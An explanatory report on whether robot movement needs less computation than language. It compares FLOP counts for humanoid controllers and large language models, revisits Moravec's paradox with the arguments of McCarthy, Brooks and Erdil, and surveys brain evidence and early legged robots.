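# Does Robot Movement Need Less Computation than Language, and What Would That Mean for When General-Purpose Robots Arrive?

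## What makes a task computationally demanding for a machine?

Neural networks now run robots as well as chatbots. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are changed during training until the outputs become useful. Engineers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, and some of the networks that control robots' movements are tiny by that measure. *HOVER* (2024), a paper from researchers at the chip company Nvidia, presents a controller of the same name that keeps a humanoid robot balanced while its body follows commanded movements. It has 1.5 million parameters, according to The Decoder, whereas a typical large language model (the kind of network behind a chatbot) has hundreds of billions. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion, about a million times as many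 as HOVER.

These figures seem to conflict with Moravec's paradox, the old observation that formal reasoning is easy for computers while perception and movement are hard. But they are weak evidence that movement needs less computation, because HOVER and a chatbot do jobs of very different breadth, and parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation a job takes.

HOVER works out how to carry out movement commands without falling over. The commands come from a person with a virtual-reality headset or joystick, or from a motion-capture system, so HOVER does not choose where to walk or what to pick up. People expect a chatbot to answer questions on subjects as different as tax law and cooking. Language models can also be small when their subject is narrow enough. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained models on short synthetic stories that use only words a typical three- or four-year-old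 understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote fluent stories several paragraphs long in almost perfect grammar, whereas general models of around 125 million parameters, trained on ordinary text, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. Much of a chatbot's size therefore probably comes from its breadth of knowledge, and comparing it with HOVER means comparing a very broad verbal skill with a narrow physical one.

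### From parameters to arithmetic

The FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, is a better measure than parameters. Counting FLOP for a language model requires knowing roughly how it produces text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common sequences of characters, often a word or a piece of one. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The network takes in the tokens so far and calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Eldan and Li give the example of a sentence about a hungry boy who "went looking for" something; a decent model will put a high probability on words for food. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass. A robot's controller works in much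 the same way, except that sensor readings go in and motor commands come out.

In a forward pass, almost every parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the network adds the product to a running sum. That multiplication and addition come to about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the fuller expression 2N + 2LTW, where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, T the length of the text in tokens and W the width of the network. The second term covers attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. People usually drop this term because it is small when T is well below 12W, but leaving it out understates the computation needed for very long documents.

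For HOVER, the rule gives 3 million FLOP per step, or 150 million FLOP/s at 50 steps a second, the rate of a later Nvidia controller. DeepSeek's model, like many large models, is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the main way commercial systems keep size from driving up running costs. The rule therefore counts only the model's 49 billion active parameters, which gives 98 billion FLOP per token. At 20 tokens a second, a comfortable pace for a reader, the total is about 2 trillion FLOP/s. DeepSeek's model thus has a million times as many parameters as HOVER but needs only about 13,000 times as much computation per second. A 10-million-parameter story model running at 20 tokens a second would need 400 million FLOP/s, less than three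 times HOVER's figure.

Controlling a robot can also take more computation than writing text. π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It has 2.7 billion parameters, a fraction of what DeepSeek's model uses for each token. But Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, count 800 tokens every time π0 processes a fresh view of the scene: 256 for each of three camera images and 32 for the instruction. Passing 800 tokens through its 2-billion-parameter language component alone takes 3.2 trillion FLOP. Ten views a second, the rate that Jiang and colleagues treat as acceptable, would take 32 trillion FLOP/s, about sixteen times what DeepSeek's model needs to write at reading pace. Huixi Technology's *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) gives a fairly similar estimate for π0's successor,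 near 17 trillion FLOP/s at only five decisions a second. A robot can manage with fewer views, because π0 outputs 50 future movements at a time, but it then reacts later to anything unexpected.

Training has its own rule. The network makes a forward pass over a piece of text, and then a backward pass works out how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, since, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains, it has to calculate the effect of the weights and of the inputs separately. Two FLOP forward and four backward make six, and so:

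training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, has 0.88 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, and its developers pretrained it on 5.03 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. For DeepSeek's model, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, it gives roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule suits learning from a fixed stock of text, but it fits less well when a robot controller learns by trial and error in a simulator, because simulating the physics also takes computation.

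### Four kinds of demand

Running compute and training compute are separate demands, and a system can need little of one and a lot of the other. The small K2-Horizon model needs under 2 billion FLOP to write a token, which a laptop can supply many times a second, but its training took more than ten trillion times as much. Robot movement is similar. The largest version of the humanoid controller in *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has 42 million parameters and takes one or two milliseconds per pass on the robot's own computer, but training it took 128 graphics processors a week.

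Data is a third demand. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, attributes differences in performance between AI systems to compute, data and algorithms, and a shortage of one is easily mistaken for a shortage of another. If a laboratory has idle processors but no recordings of hands tying knots, buying more processors will not teach a robot to tie them. People had written trillions of words before anybody wanted to train on them, but nobody had kept a comparable record of forces and finger positions. For some physical skills, a simulator can generate the experience instead. HOVER's simulator ran 10,000 times faster than real time, so a year of practice took about 50 minutes on a single processor. In such cases, computation can substitute for recorded data. Later sections consider how far this extends to skills beyond balance.

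A task is also more demanding when the machine has to finish each calculation by a deadline. A chatbot's answer is just as correct if it arrives two seconds late, but a robot's command may not be, because the cup it is reaching for may have moved. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) puts the time available for each command at roughly 33 milliseconds when a robot is working in contact with objects. The four robot models tested took between 117 and 396 milliseconds per forward calculation on a powerful desktop graphics card. Designers can keep the robot from pausing by starting the next calculation while it is still carrying out the last set of movements, but the robot then acts on old images. In the paper's simulated tests, the most aggressive overlap reduced accuracy by up to 56 percentage points.

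Meeting a deadline is a different requirement from performing many FLOP/s. A data centre has computing power to spare, but sending data there and back over a network uses up part of the robot's 33-millisecond deadline. Moving parameters out of memory also takes time, sometimes more than the arithmetic does, so a FLOP count alone cannot show whether a robot will respond soon enough.

### Three layers of robot control

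Controlling a robot involves several jobs with very different mixes of these demands. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot company Figure, describes an unusually clear division of the work.

In the bottom layer, a network keeps the body stable and tracks a motion. In Figure's robot, this network has 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second. It receives joint states and body motion, but no camera images, and outputs motor commands. By the 2-FLOP rule, it needs about 20 billion FLOP/s. HOVER and SONIC also belong to this layer, as does most locomotion (moving the whole body through space by balancing, walking or running).

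The layer above it uses sight and touch to guide manipulation, which means using hands, grippers or arms to grasp, move and change things. Figure's version uses images from cameras in the head and palms and pressure readings from the fingertips to set a target for every joint 200 times a second, and the bottom layer then tracks those targets. Together, the two lower layers do what roboticists call motor control, which means turning a movement goal and sensor readings into motor commands many times a second.

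The top layer interprets the scene and the spoken or written request, decides what to do, and passes down goals such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) note in *Where Does a Robot Think* that this planning layer updates only a few times a second and can tolerate the delay of a wireless link, so it can run in a data centre. The fast layers have to stay on the robot or very close to it.

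Real robots don't always separate these layers, and some use a single network from camera to motor. Even when designers keep the layers apart, physics links them. Lifting a heavy pan, for example, shifts the balance of the whole body. *Common misconceptions about the complexity in robotics vs AI* (Harimus, 2024), a blog essay by a robotics researcher, gives the example of someone bumped from behind while holding a full lunch tray. The person has to regain their balance and keep the tray level, and which takes priority depends on what they are trying to do, so even a low-level reflex depends on a high-level goal.

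### Three strengths of the thesis

The claim that movement needs less computation than language can mean three things. The evidence differs a good deal among them, so each needs its own name.

The narrow claim is that balance and gait take less computation to run than language. It covers only the bottom layer of control and the compute used to run it. The figures for HOVER and DeepSeek's model support the claim if "language" means what a present-day chatbot does, but they hardly support it if "language" means telling a toddler's story.

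The broad claim extends this to all motor control, including the skilled handling of objects. π0's use of 32 trillion FLOP/s is evidence against this claim but does not refute it. Part of that computation is used to recognise objects and interpret the instruction, which is arguably not motor control, and a much smaller network might be able to do the same tasks.

The strongest claim is that motor control also takes less computation, and perhaps less data, to learn than language does. A network's small size cannot establish this, because it shows only how much computation the trained network needs to run, not how much it took to find the right values for its 42 million parameters.

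The three claims differ greatly in how useful they are for forecasting. If only the narrow claim holds, legs will not delay useful robots, but little else follows. The broad claim would suggest that the chips a robot can carry are good enough. Only the learning claim gives a reason to expect that training runs no larger than those used for today's chatbots could produce a skilled robot, and developers would still need to find the data.

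All such comparisons are between systems that exist at a given date, and a task may require less computation than those systems use. Three months after its paper on the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, which uses 49 billion parameters for each token, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that a successor with at most 16 billion active parameters performs about as well. The computation used to run a chatbot is therefore falling quickly, and the conclusion that movement needs less computation than language could weaken without any change in robotics.

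### What a general-purpose robot would have to do

In this report, a general-purpose robot can do most ordinary physical tasks in places and with objects that are new to it. It need not have a human shape. The robots already used in car factories do not qualify, because they repeat one programmed job at one station and stop being useful when the job changes.

A machine picking up a mug of coffee can face many situations it has not met before. Harimus points out that the mug may be empty or full to the brim, have something resting on top of it, or be stuck to the table with spilled honey. People adjust to these differences without noticing. A programmer who wrote out the movements for one case would have to rewrite them for the next, and a kitchen contains hundreds of objects, each with its own complications.

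An ordinary chore can take dozens of actions. In Figure's demonstration, a robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher in four minutes, walking across a full-sized kitchen and carrying out 61 separate actions without human help. It closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. A general-purpose robot would have to do the same in a kitchen it had never seen, with a different dishwasher latch and different crockery, and then do the laundry. It would also have to recover from its own mistakes and make serious errors far less often than people accept from a chatbot. As an example of a serious error, Harimus describes a robot electrician that cuts the wrong wire and sets the house on fire.

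## Why was movement thought to need more computation than reasoning?

The belief grew out of a disagreement at Stanford University in the 1970s about whether computers were already fast enough for artificial intelligence. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Hans Moravec recalls that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought they probably were and that AI needed major theoretical breakthroughs instead. Moravec, who was McCarthy's student, was trying to get a computer to judge distances from pairs of camera images. He recalls that the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do even that in real time.

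A PDP-10 computer carried out roughly a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), AI researchers' machines stayed near that speed from 1960 to 1990 because research budgets fell about as fast as the price of computing. These machines were fast enough for programs that played games or drew logical inferences to reach modest human levels, but far too weak to process camera images at a useful speed. A single image filled the memory, and serious analysis of it took hours, Moravec writes in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). Around 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that steered by stereo vision, needed five hours to cover 30 metres.

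Moravec first estimated the shortfall in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He assumed that the human visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, one after another, to each image of a million points, and that it handles ten images a second. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level vision even on a machine a billion times faster. He also argued that if speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to show the method working slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

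This is a good objection, since a program that interprets a photograph has no deadline. But a researcher who waits two days for each result cannot try many ideas, and Moravec had argued in his essay that faster machines would let people compare rival schemes by experiment. McCarthy partly agreed, and their views were closer than Moravec's later account suggests. McCarthy wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in processing power.

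### The retina calculation

For a better estimate, Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers already knew how to program. He chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye, which does some processing of its own before it sends signals to the brain. The calculation in his *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) starts from the million nerve fibres that leave the retina. Each fibre signals differences in brightness, over space or over time, in one small patch of the image, so together they deliver a million detections of edges and movement. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. So:

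1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If all of it computes as intensively as the retina does, matching it takes 10⁵ times the retina's 10⁹ instructions per second, or 10¹⁴. That is 100 million times the speed of the machines Moravec started with.

His total had risen a hundredfold by then. In the early 1970s he counted switching events in the brain, compared them with switching in computer circuits, and got about 10¹². In the mid-1980s he started from the retina instead, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up from the retina by volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got his final figure of 10¹⁴. He used these totals to forecast when robots would match various animals.

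Moravec's estimate depends more on how he scales from the retina to the whole brain than the change between his published totals suggests. His 1998 chapter puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, and scaling by those counts would bring the estimate back down to 10¹². He called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with special-purpose chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only one thirtieth efficient at chess, which would make the numbers agree. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The computation needed for a task also depends heavily on how good the program is. The position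 paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) says it is now not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of recent years.

The retina calculation is also limited as evidence about movement because it measures only seeing and includes nothing for muscles, joints or balance. HOVER, the small humanoid controller, has no camera input and needs about 150 million FLOP/s, less than a sixth of what Moravec allotted to the retina alone. (An instruction and a FLOP are different units, but close enough for this comparison.) Moravec's robots needed so much computation mainly because they had to use vision to navigate. In his essay *ripples and puddles*, he granted that existing hardware might plausibly be enough for reasoning, but he found the idea "preposterous for sensing".

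### What counted as reasoning

Moravec's paradox comes from a sentence in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the book goes on to praise STRIPS, a planning program from the 1970s. A programmer gave STRIPS a list of facts, such as which block stood on which, and a list of permitted actions, such as how a block could move. The program then searched for a sequence of actions that reached a goal.

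Moravec's comparison involved tasks with complete, fixed rules, such as checkers and block-stacking, and left out open-ended conversation, which has no such rules. The enormous size of today's language models therefore doesn't contradict him. He estimated that matching everything a brain does, including language, would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, so he had no reason to expect that a machine could talk like a person with little computation.

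His sentence is also about what is hard to achieve, and it doesn't mention how much computation a task takes once a machine can do it. Later writers have mixed the two. For example, *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) presents the paradox as a claim that grasping objects, socialising and recognising emotions require "intense computational resources". That may be true of some of these tasks, but it needs separate evidence.

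### The argument from evolution

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that movement is difficult based on how long it took to evolve, rather than on a count of operations. By the dates in his *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), single-celled life arose about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Agriculture is 19,000 years old, and writing less than 5,000. Because most of that time passed while animals were evolving the ability to move and sense, Brooks concluded that those abilities must be much harder, and that language, reason and expert knowledge must be "all rather simple" once a creature can move around and sense a changing world well enough to survive.

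He considered one alternative reading, that symbols were the decisive invention and that AI researchers could start from them and skip the earlier stages. He answered that robots built on symbolic reasoning performed worse than robots built his way.

The evolutionary timeline is weaker evidence than it looks. By Brooks's dates, almost three billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before there were any fish, and for most of that time nothing had a nervous system. McCarthy had already made this point in his comments on Moravec, writing that evolution apparently spent most of its time on the lower levels, perhaps even on single cells that had not yet developed sex. Counting from the first fish, movement still had some 550 million years and writing only 5,000, so the gap is still large. But the time it took to evolve a design measures how hard the design was to find, not how much computation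 it uses.

Brooks's robots used very little computation. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars that wandered, avoided obstacles and chased moving things, and each one's control program fit on a chip of 256 logic gates. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, walked over rough ground without a central model of its body; simple circuits linked its force sensors and whiskers fairly directly to its leg motors. Herbert collected empty soda cans from desks in people's offices. Its laser scanner produced an image of 256 by 32 points every second, and four slow processors each ran about 30 instructions for every point. The total was roughly a million instructions a second, about the speed of the PDP-10 that Moravec had found hopelessly slow.

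Herbert needed so little computation because its image had about 8,000 points instead of a million, and because it looked for only one kind of object. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, whether or not it was a can. Genghis had six legs, so it rarely had to work to keep its balance. These robots don't show that all movement needs little computation, but they do show that the man who called movement the hard part of intelligence didn't mean that it takes a lot of computation to run.

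In a December 2024 version of the evolutionary argument, Ege Erdil considers more carefully what evolution could have done. Erdil first estimates the brain's computing power from its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which each fire between 1 and 100 times a second. If one firing does about as much work as one multiplication and addition in an artificial network, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Moravec arrived at the bottom of that range by a different method, but the range spans a factor of 100, so the overlap is not surprising.

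Erdil next compares the brain with the genome. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 terabytes, whereas he puts the whole human genome at about 400 megabytes. Other estimates are twice that, which is still far too small to hold the strengths of a person's synapses. The genome can only specify the brain's general layout, the way it learns, and some instincts. On this view, evolution produced the network and its training method, and each person trains the network during their own life. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years. Training DeepSeek's largest model took around 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule, so the brain has no obvious advantage in computation. It also learns from far less data than a large AI model does. Erdil infers that whatever people still do better must come from better algorithms.

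Erdil expects the brain's best algorithms to be for skills that are both old and valuable for survival, because natural selection is slow and acts only on traits that affect reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but communicating well is of little use among animals that communicate badly, so selection for it was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly. He adds that strong selection leaves people with similar abilities, and that we tend to call a task easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well. This is why walking seems easy, while mathematical research, where people's abilities differ much more, seems hard.

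From this he derived an order of automation. Tasks come early if evolution has not worked on them much and if AI can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime:

- The first to go are the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, along with software engineering and arts such as novel-writing and composing that need no physical skill.
- Large parts of senior management might follow the same logic, but data is scarce there, and for social and legal reasons he expects people to keep the jobs.
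- Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons resist longest. Teachers and pharmacists mostly work in person too, but Erdil doesn't count them here, because their work demands little dexterity.

AI has followed the predicted order so far and is much further along in mathematics and programming than in plumbing. But two years is a short test, and one could have predicted much the same order from the abundance of text and code, without considering evolution.

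Erdil also acknowledges a gap in his reasoning, since extra time helps only if evolution did not find the best design early on. He takes AI's poor performance at some tasks as a sign that there were many better designs left to find, but he says this is not decisive. It is also a little circular, because the theory is meant to explain that poor performance.

The survey *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) offers similar evidence from childhood. A seven-year-old with experience of only one body can open drawers, catch a flying toy and play the piano, while robot policies trained on over a million recorded movements from dozens of robots still fail at tasks this simple. The survey attributes the gap to how the nervous system is organised, since the child has had only seven years of data. But seven years contain over 30,000 waking hours, while a million recordings of half a minute each would contain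 about 8,000 hours, so part of the child's advantage may come from more practice.

### What brains show about the cost of movement

If movement takes more computation than thought, the brain should devote more neurons to it, and at first sight it does. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts only 16 billion of them, or 19%, in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people associate with thinking. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the head. Damage to the cerebellum makes people clumsy and unsteady and slurs their speech, which is why doctors long regarded it as an organ of movement.

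The cerebellum's large share of the brain's neurons is weak evidence that movement needs more computation than reasoning. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, explain that only the older parts of the cerebellum deal with balance, eye movements and control of the body. The large outer regions connect with the parts of the cortex that handle language and other thinking, and grew along with them. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that mammals in general, not just those with skilled hands, have gained about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. Neuron counts are also a poor measure of computation because neurons differ greatly in how many synapses they have.

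Elephants provide the best evidence that movement can need a lot of computation. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total, and found 251 billion of them in the cerebellum. They suggest that this unusually large share may reflect sensorimotor specialisation, and the trunk is the obvious candidate. If they are right, fine control of a flexible, sensitive limb can take a very large number of neurons.

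Fiez and Stoodley reject as a myth the popular story that the few people born without a cerebellum move and think normally, which would imply that the organ's tens of billions of neurons are dispensable. In every well-studied case, the person had movement problems such as late walking and slurred speech, and cognitive problems such as delayed language. The evidence is thin because many of those affected die early, and *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* describes the surviving data as few and inconsistent. People with cerebellar damage lose timing and coordination but are not paralysed. The rest of the brain can apparently produce passable movement, and the cerebellum makes it quick and accurate.

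Insects are better evidence that basic movement needs little computation. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons (Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*), yet it performs aerobatics guided by vision, follows smells while walking or flying, courts and fights. Moravec's 1998 chapter equates a neuron with about 1,000 instructions per second, so a whole fly would equal fewer than 200 million, close to what HOVER uses to keep a humanoid upright. The comparison is loose, and a humanoid has less room for error, since a fall may break something while a fly usually survives hitting a window. Still, the fly makes it hard to believe that agile movement in itself requires a supercomputer.

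Zheng and Meister are better known for their estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A fast typist, their simplest example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Laboratory tests in which people moved their arms rapidly between targets gave 10 to 12 bits per second. A single eye takes in over a billion. Zheng and Meister therefore distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast streams of sensation and muscle commands, from an "inner brain", which makes the few slow choices that govern behaviour.

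The estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out most of what motor control does, so it doesn't establish that deciding takes little computation while seeing and moving take a lot. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, such as pressing a different key, but not pressing the same key slightly harder. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. The figure also covers measurements that vary widely. A study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes the 10-bit estimate as contested.

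Even a perfect measurement of information rates would not settle which activity needs more computation, because a low rate can still require a lot of it. A language model writing 20 tokens a second, at about four characters per token, produces around 80 characters a second. That is roughly 80 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's estimate of about one bit per character. DeepSeek's largest model uses about 2 trillion FLOP/s to do this, or 25 billion FLOP per bit. Choosing the next word well takes a lot of computation even though the word carries little information. The same may be true of the brain, and Zheng and Meister admit they cannot explain why the inner brain needs so many neurons.

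### Was the paradox ever tested?

Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that all this explains something nobody has shown to be true. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. He knows of no such test. He argues that AI researchers mostly discuss two kinds of task. Some, such as playing football, are easy for people but hard for machines, and researchers discuss them because success is clearly possible and would be progress. Others, such as searching the web, are discussed because they are useful and machines find them easier than people do. Researchers ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both, like telling how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, like predicting share prices. Leaving out those two groups produces a strong negative correlation between difficulty for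 people and difficulty for AI, even if none exists across all tasks.

He is right that "what is easy for people is hard for machines" is false as a general rule, so how hard a chore feels is not a sound basis for forecasting robots. The objection is weaker against claims about particular skills. Moravec estimated the computation needed for vision by counting the instructions that an edge detector used and the number of edges to detect, so the selection of examples cannot explain his result.

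Narayanan's own account of computer vision tends to support Moravec. People cited vision as proof of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became good at recognising objects. Narayanan notes that the main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s but had to wait for graphics processors, chips that do very many calculations in parallel. Computing power had therefore been a large part of the obstacle, as Moravec said, but McCarthy was also right that it was not enough, since the machines needed neural networks instead of the hand-written methods of 1976.

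Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Reasoning may be recent, but it rests on common sense and other abilities that animals acquired over hundreds of millions of years, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a computer could learn with little computation. Programs like STRIPS worked only where the rules were complete, not in the open world, which is consistent with Moravec's narrow meaning of "reasoning". Narayanan suggests that progress depends more on whether a machine can get quick and accurate feedback on its attempts, as it can in chess but not in legal argument. AI's recent advances in mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a proof, fit that suggestion at least as well as they fit Erdil's.

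He also warns against taking comfort in the paradox. Robotics could go from notoriously hard to largely solved within a few years, as vision did, and an argument from evolution would not have predicted the change.

### Hard to find, cheap to run

Small networks may be able to control movement even if evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on it, because the computation needed to find a design can grow much faster with the design's size than the computation needed to run it. Suppose a control circuit involves 100 yes-or-no design choices. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰, and a blind search might have to try a large share of them. Running the one that works could take only a hundred or so steps. Moravec wrote in 1976 that the number of possibilities to examine usually rises exponentially with the number of components in the solution.

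He saw the same trade-off in programming. A program in Lisp, a convenient high-level language, might run 10 to 100 times slower than one written painstakingly in machine code, but it took much less time to write. Evolution had a long time to produce efficient designs, and there was strong pressure towards them because surplus neurons burn energy that an animal has to find as food. Moravec noted that the few nervous systems whose wiring biologists had worked out consisted of "efficient, clever, assemblies". Zheng and Meister likewise find little duplication, since many types of neuron in the fruit fly exist in just two copies, one on each side of the brain.

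On this account, Erdil's argument and HOVER's 1.5 million parameters are compatible. Heavy selection produces good algorithms, which get more done with less computation. Engineers who lack a good algorithm must compensate with faster chips or more data, so the task looks as if it needs a great deal of computation. Once somebody finds an efficient method, performing the task can take much less. Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search to find one. McCarthy objected in 1976 that evolution can reach only some of the possible designs. Engineers can also simulate thousands of falls, any of which might kill a real animal.

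The search also has to be done only once for machines, because a robot can copy what another robot has learned, whereas every child has to learn to walk. Moravec expected in 1998 that factories would train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot could carry, then load the results into large numbers of robots. Developers now train humanoid controllers in much this way.

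Some old skills still need a lot of computation. Sight is about as old as swimming and has been under equally strong selection, yet it takes up an enormous amount of brain tissue. By Zheng and Meister's figures, the first visual area of the human cortex has about 10,000 modules of 100,000 neurons each. That is a billion neurons, thousands of times as many as a fly has in total. Selection removes waste, but even an efficient solution to a large problem may need many neurons. Handling an unfamiliar object requires sight and touch as well as muscle control, so its long evolutionary history is no reason to expect it to need as little computation as keeping one's balance.

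## How much computing did walking and language each take to achieve?

If skills as old as walking take little computation once a good method is known, robots should have been able to perform them on slow computers. Balance fits that expectation, since a one-legged robot hopped freely around a laboratory in 1983 using a computer that ran about a million instructions a second. Fluent conversation on almost any subject arrived around 2022, after training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. But hopping is a small part of movement, and some language tasks also ran on the computers of the 1970s, so the two dates are less informative than they look.

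### Walking machines

Shakey, an early mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute worked on from 1966 to 1972, hardly tested movement at all. The team considered jointed limbs and delicate grasping irrelevant, according to the project's ground rules, reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), so Shakey rolled on wheels over nearly flat floors. A mainframe controlled it by radio, first an SDS-940 and from 1971 a PDP-10. These computers mainly interpreted television pictures and made plans with a program called STRIPS. The team made the pictures as easy to interpret as it could, using plain blocks and wedges painted red, grey or white and lighting that removed most shadows.

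Vision also explains why the Stanford Cart took five hours to cover 30 metres. The robot rolled one metre at a time, then stopped for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer analysed its pictures and planned a route. *Stanford Cart*, an online history of the vehicle, gives the computer's speed as about 2.5 million instructions a second, so each metre took roughly two billion instructions.

Marc Raibert, who founded the Leg Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in 1981 and later moved it to MIT, left vision out. He wanted to study balance, so his first robot had a single springy leg and had to keep hopping to stay up. *Legged Robots* (Raibert, 1986) describes a controller with three largely independent parts. One pushed with the leg on every bounce to keep the hops at the right height. Another set where the foot would land, which controlled the forward speed. The third turned the hip while the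 foot was on the ground to keep the body upright.

The landing rule is short enough to write out. In the form that Raibert gave in his book *Legged Robots That Balance*, the foot lands ahead of the body's centre by:

distance = v × T / 2 + k × (v − d)

Here v is the robot's speed, d is the desired speed, T is how long the foot stays on the ground, and k is a number engineers tune. The first term places the foot halfway along the distance the body will cover during the bounce, so the body spends as long behind the foot as in front of it and its speed stays the same. The second term moves the foot further forward when the robot is going too fast, which slows it down. The whole rule takes five arithmetic operations.

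The free-standing hopper's computer was a VAX-11/780, which ran at about 1 MIPS and updated the controls every 8 milliseconds. That allowed at most 8,000 instructions per update, and the programs saved time by looking up square roots and trigonometric functions in tables. HOVER, a small present-day humanoid controller, uses 3 million FLOP per step. At its top speed of 4.8 miles an hour, or about two metres a second, the hopper covered a metre in under half a second, using fewer than half a million instructions. That is thousands of times fewer than the Cart used, but the Cart also had to see where it was going.

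The method also worked for robots with more legs. A four-legged robot trotted in 1984 by using each pair of legs like a single leg. *Dynamic Legged Locomotion in Robots and Animals* (Raibert, Playter and colleagues, 1995) lists a two-legged robot that ran at 13.1 miles an hour in 1989, though a mechanical constraint kept it from falling sideways. Another biped, free to fall in any direction, did its first somersault in 1992 and landed seven out of ten somersaults on its best day.

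Slow computers may not have delayed these robots. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used parts from a toy construction set to build a small truck that balanced a pole using only two switches as sensors. Raibert writes that progress on legged machines was slow because balancing them seemed so difficult, and that experiments began only in the late 1970s. Hopping therefore needs at most the computing power of the VAX, and may need much less.

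One kind of walking requires no computation. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes two-legged machines with no motor or computer that walk down a shallow slope with a gait much like a person's. Gravity supplies the energy, and the swing of the legs keeps the rhythm steady. These machines can do little else, but they show how much of walking a well-proportioned body can do without computation.

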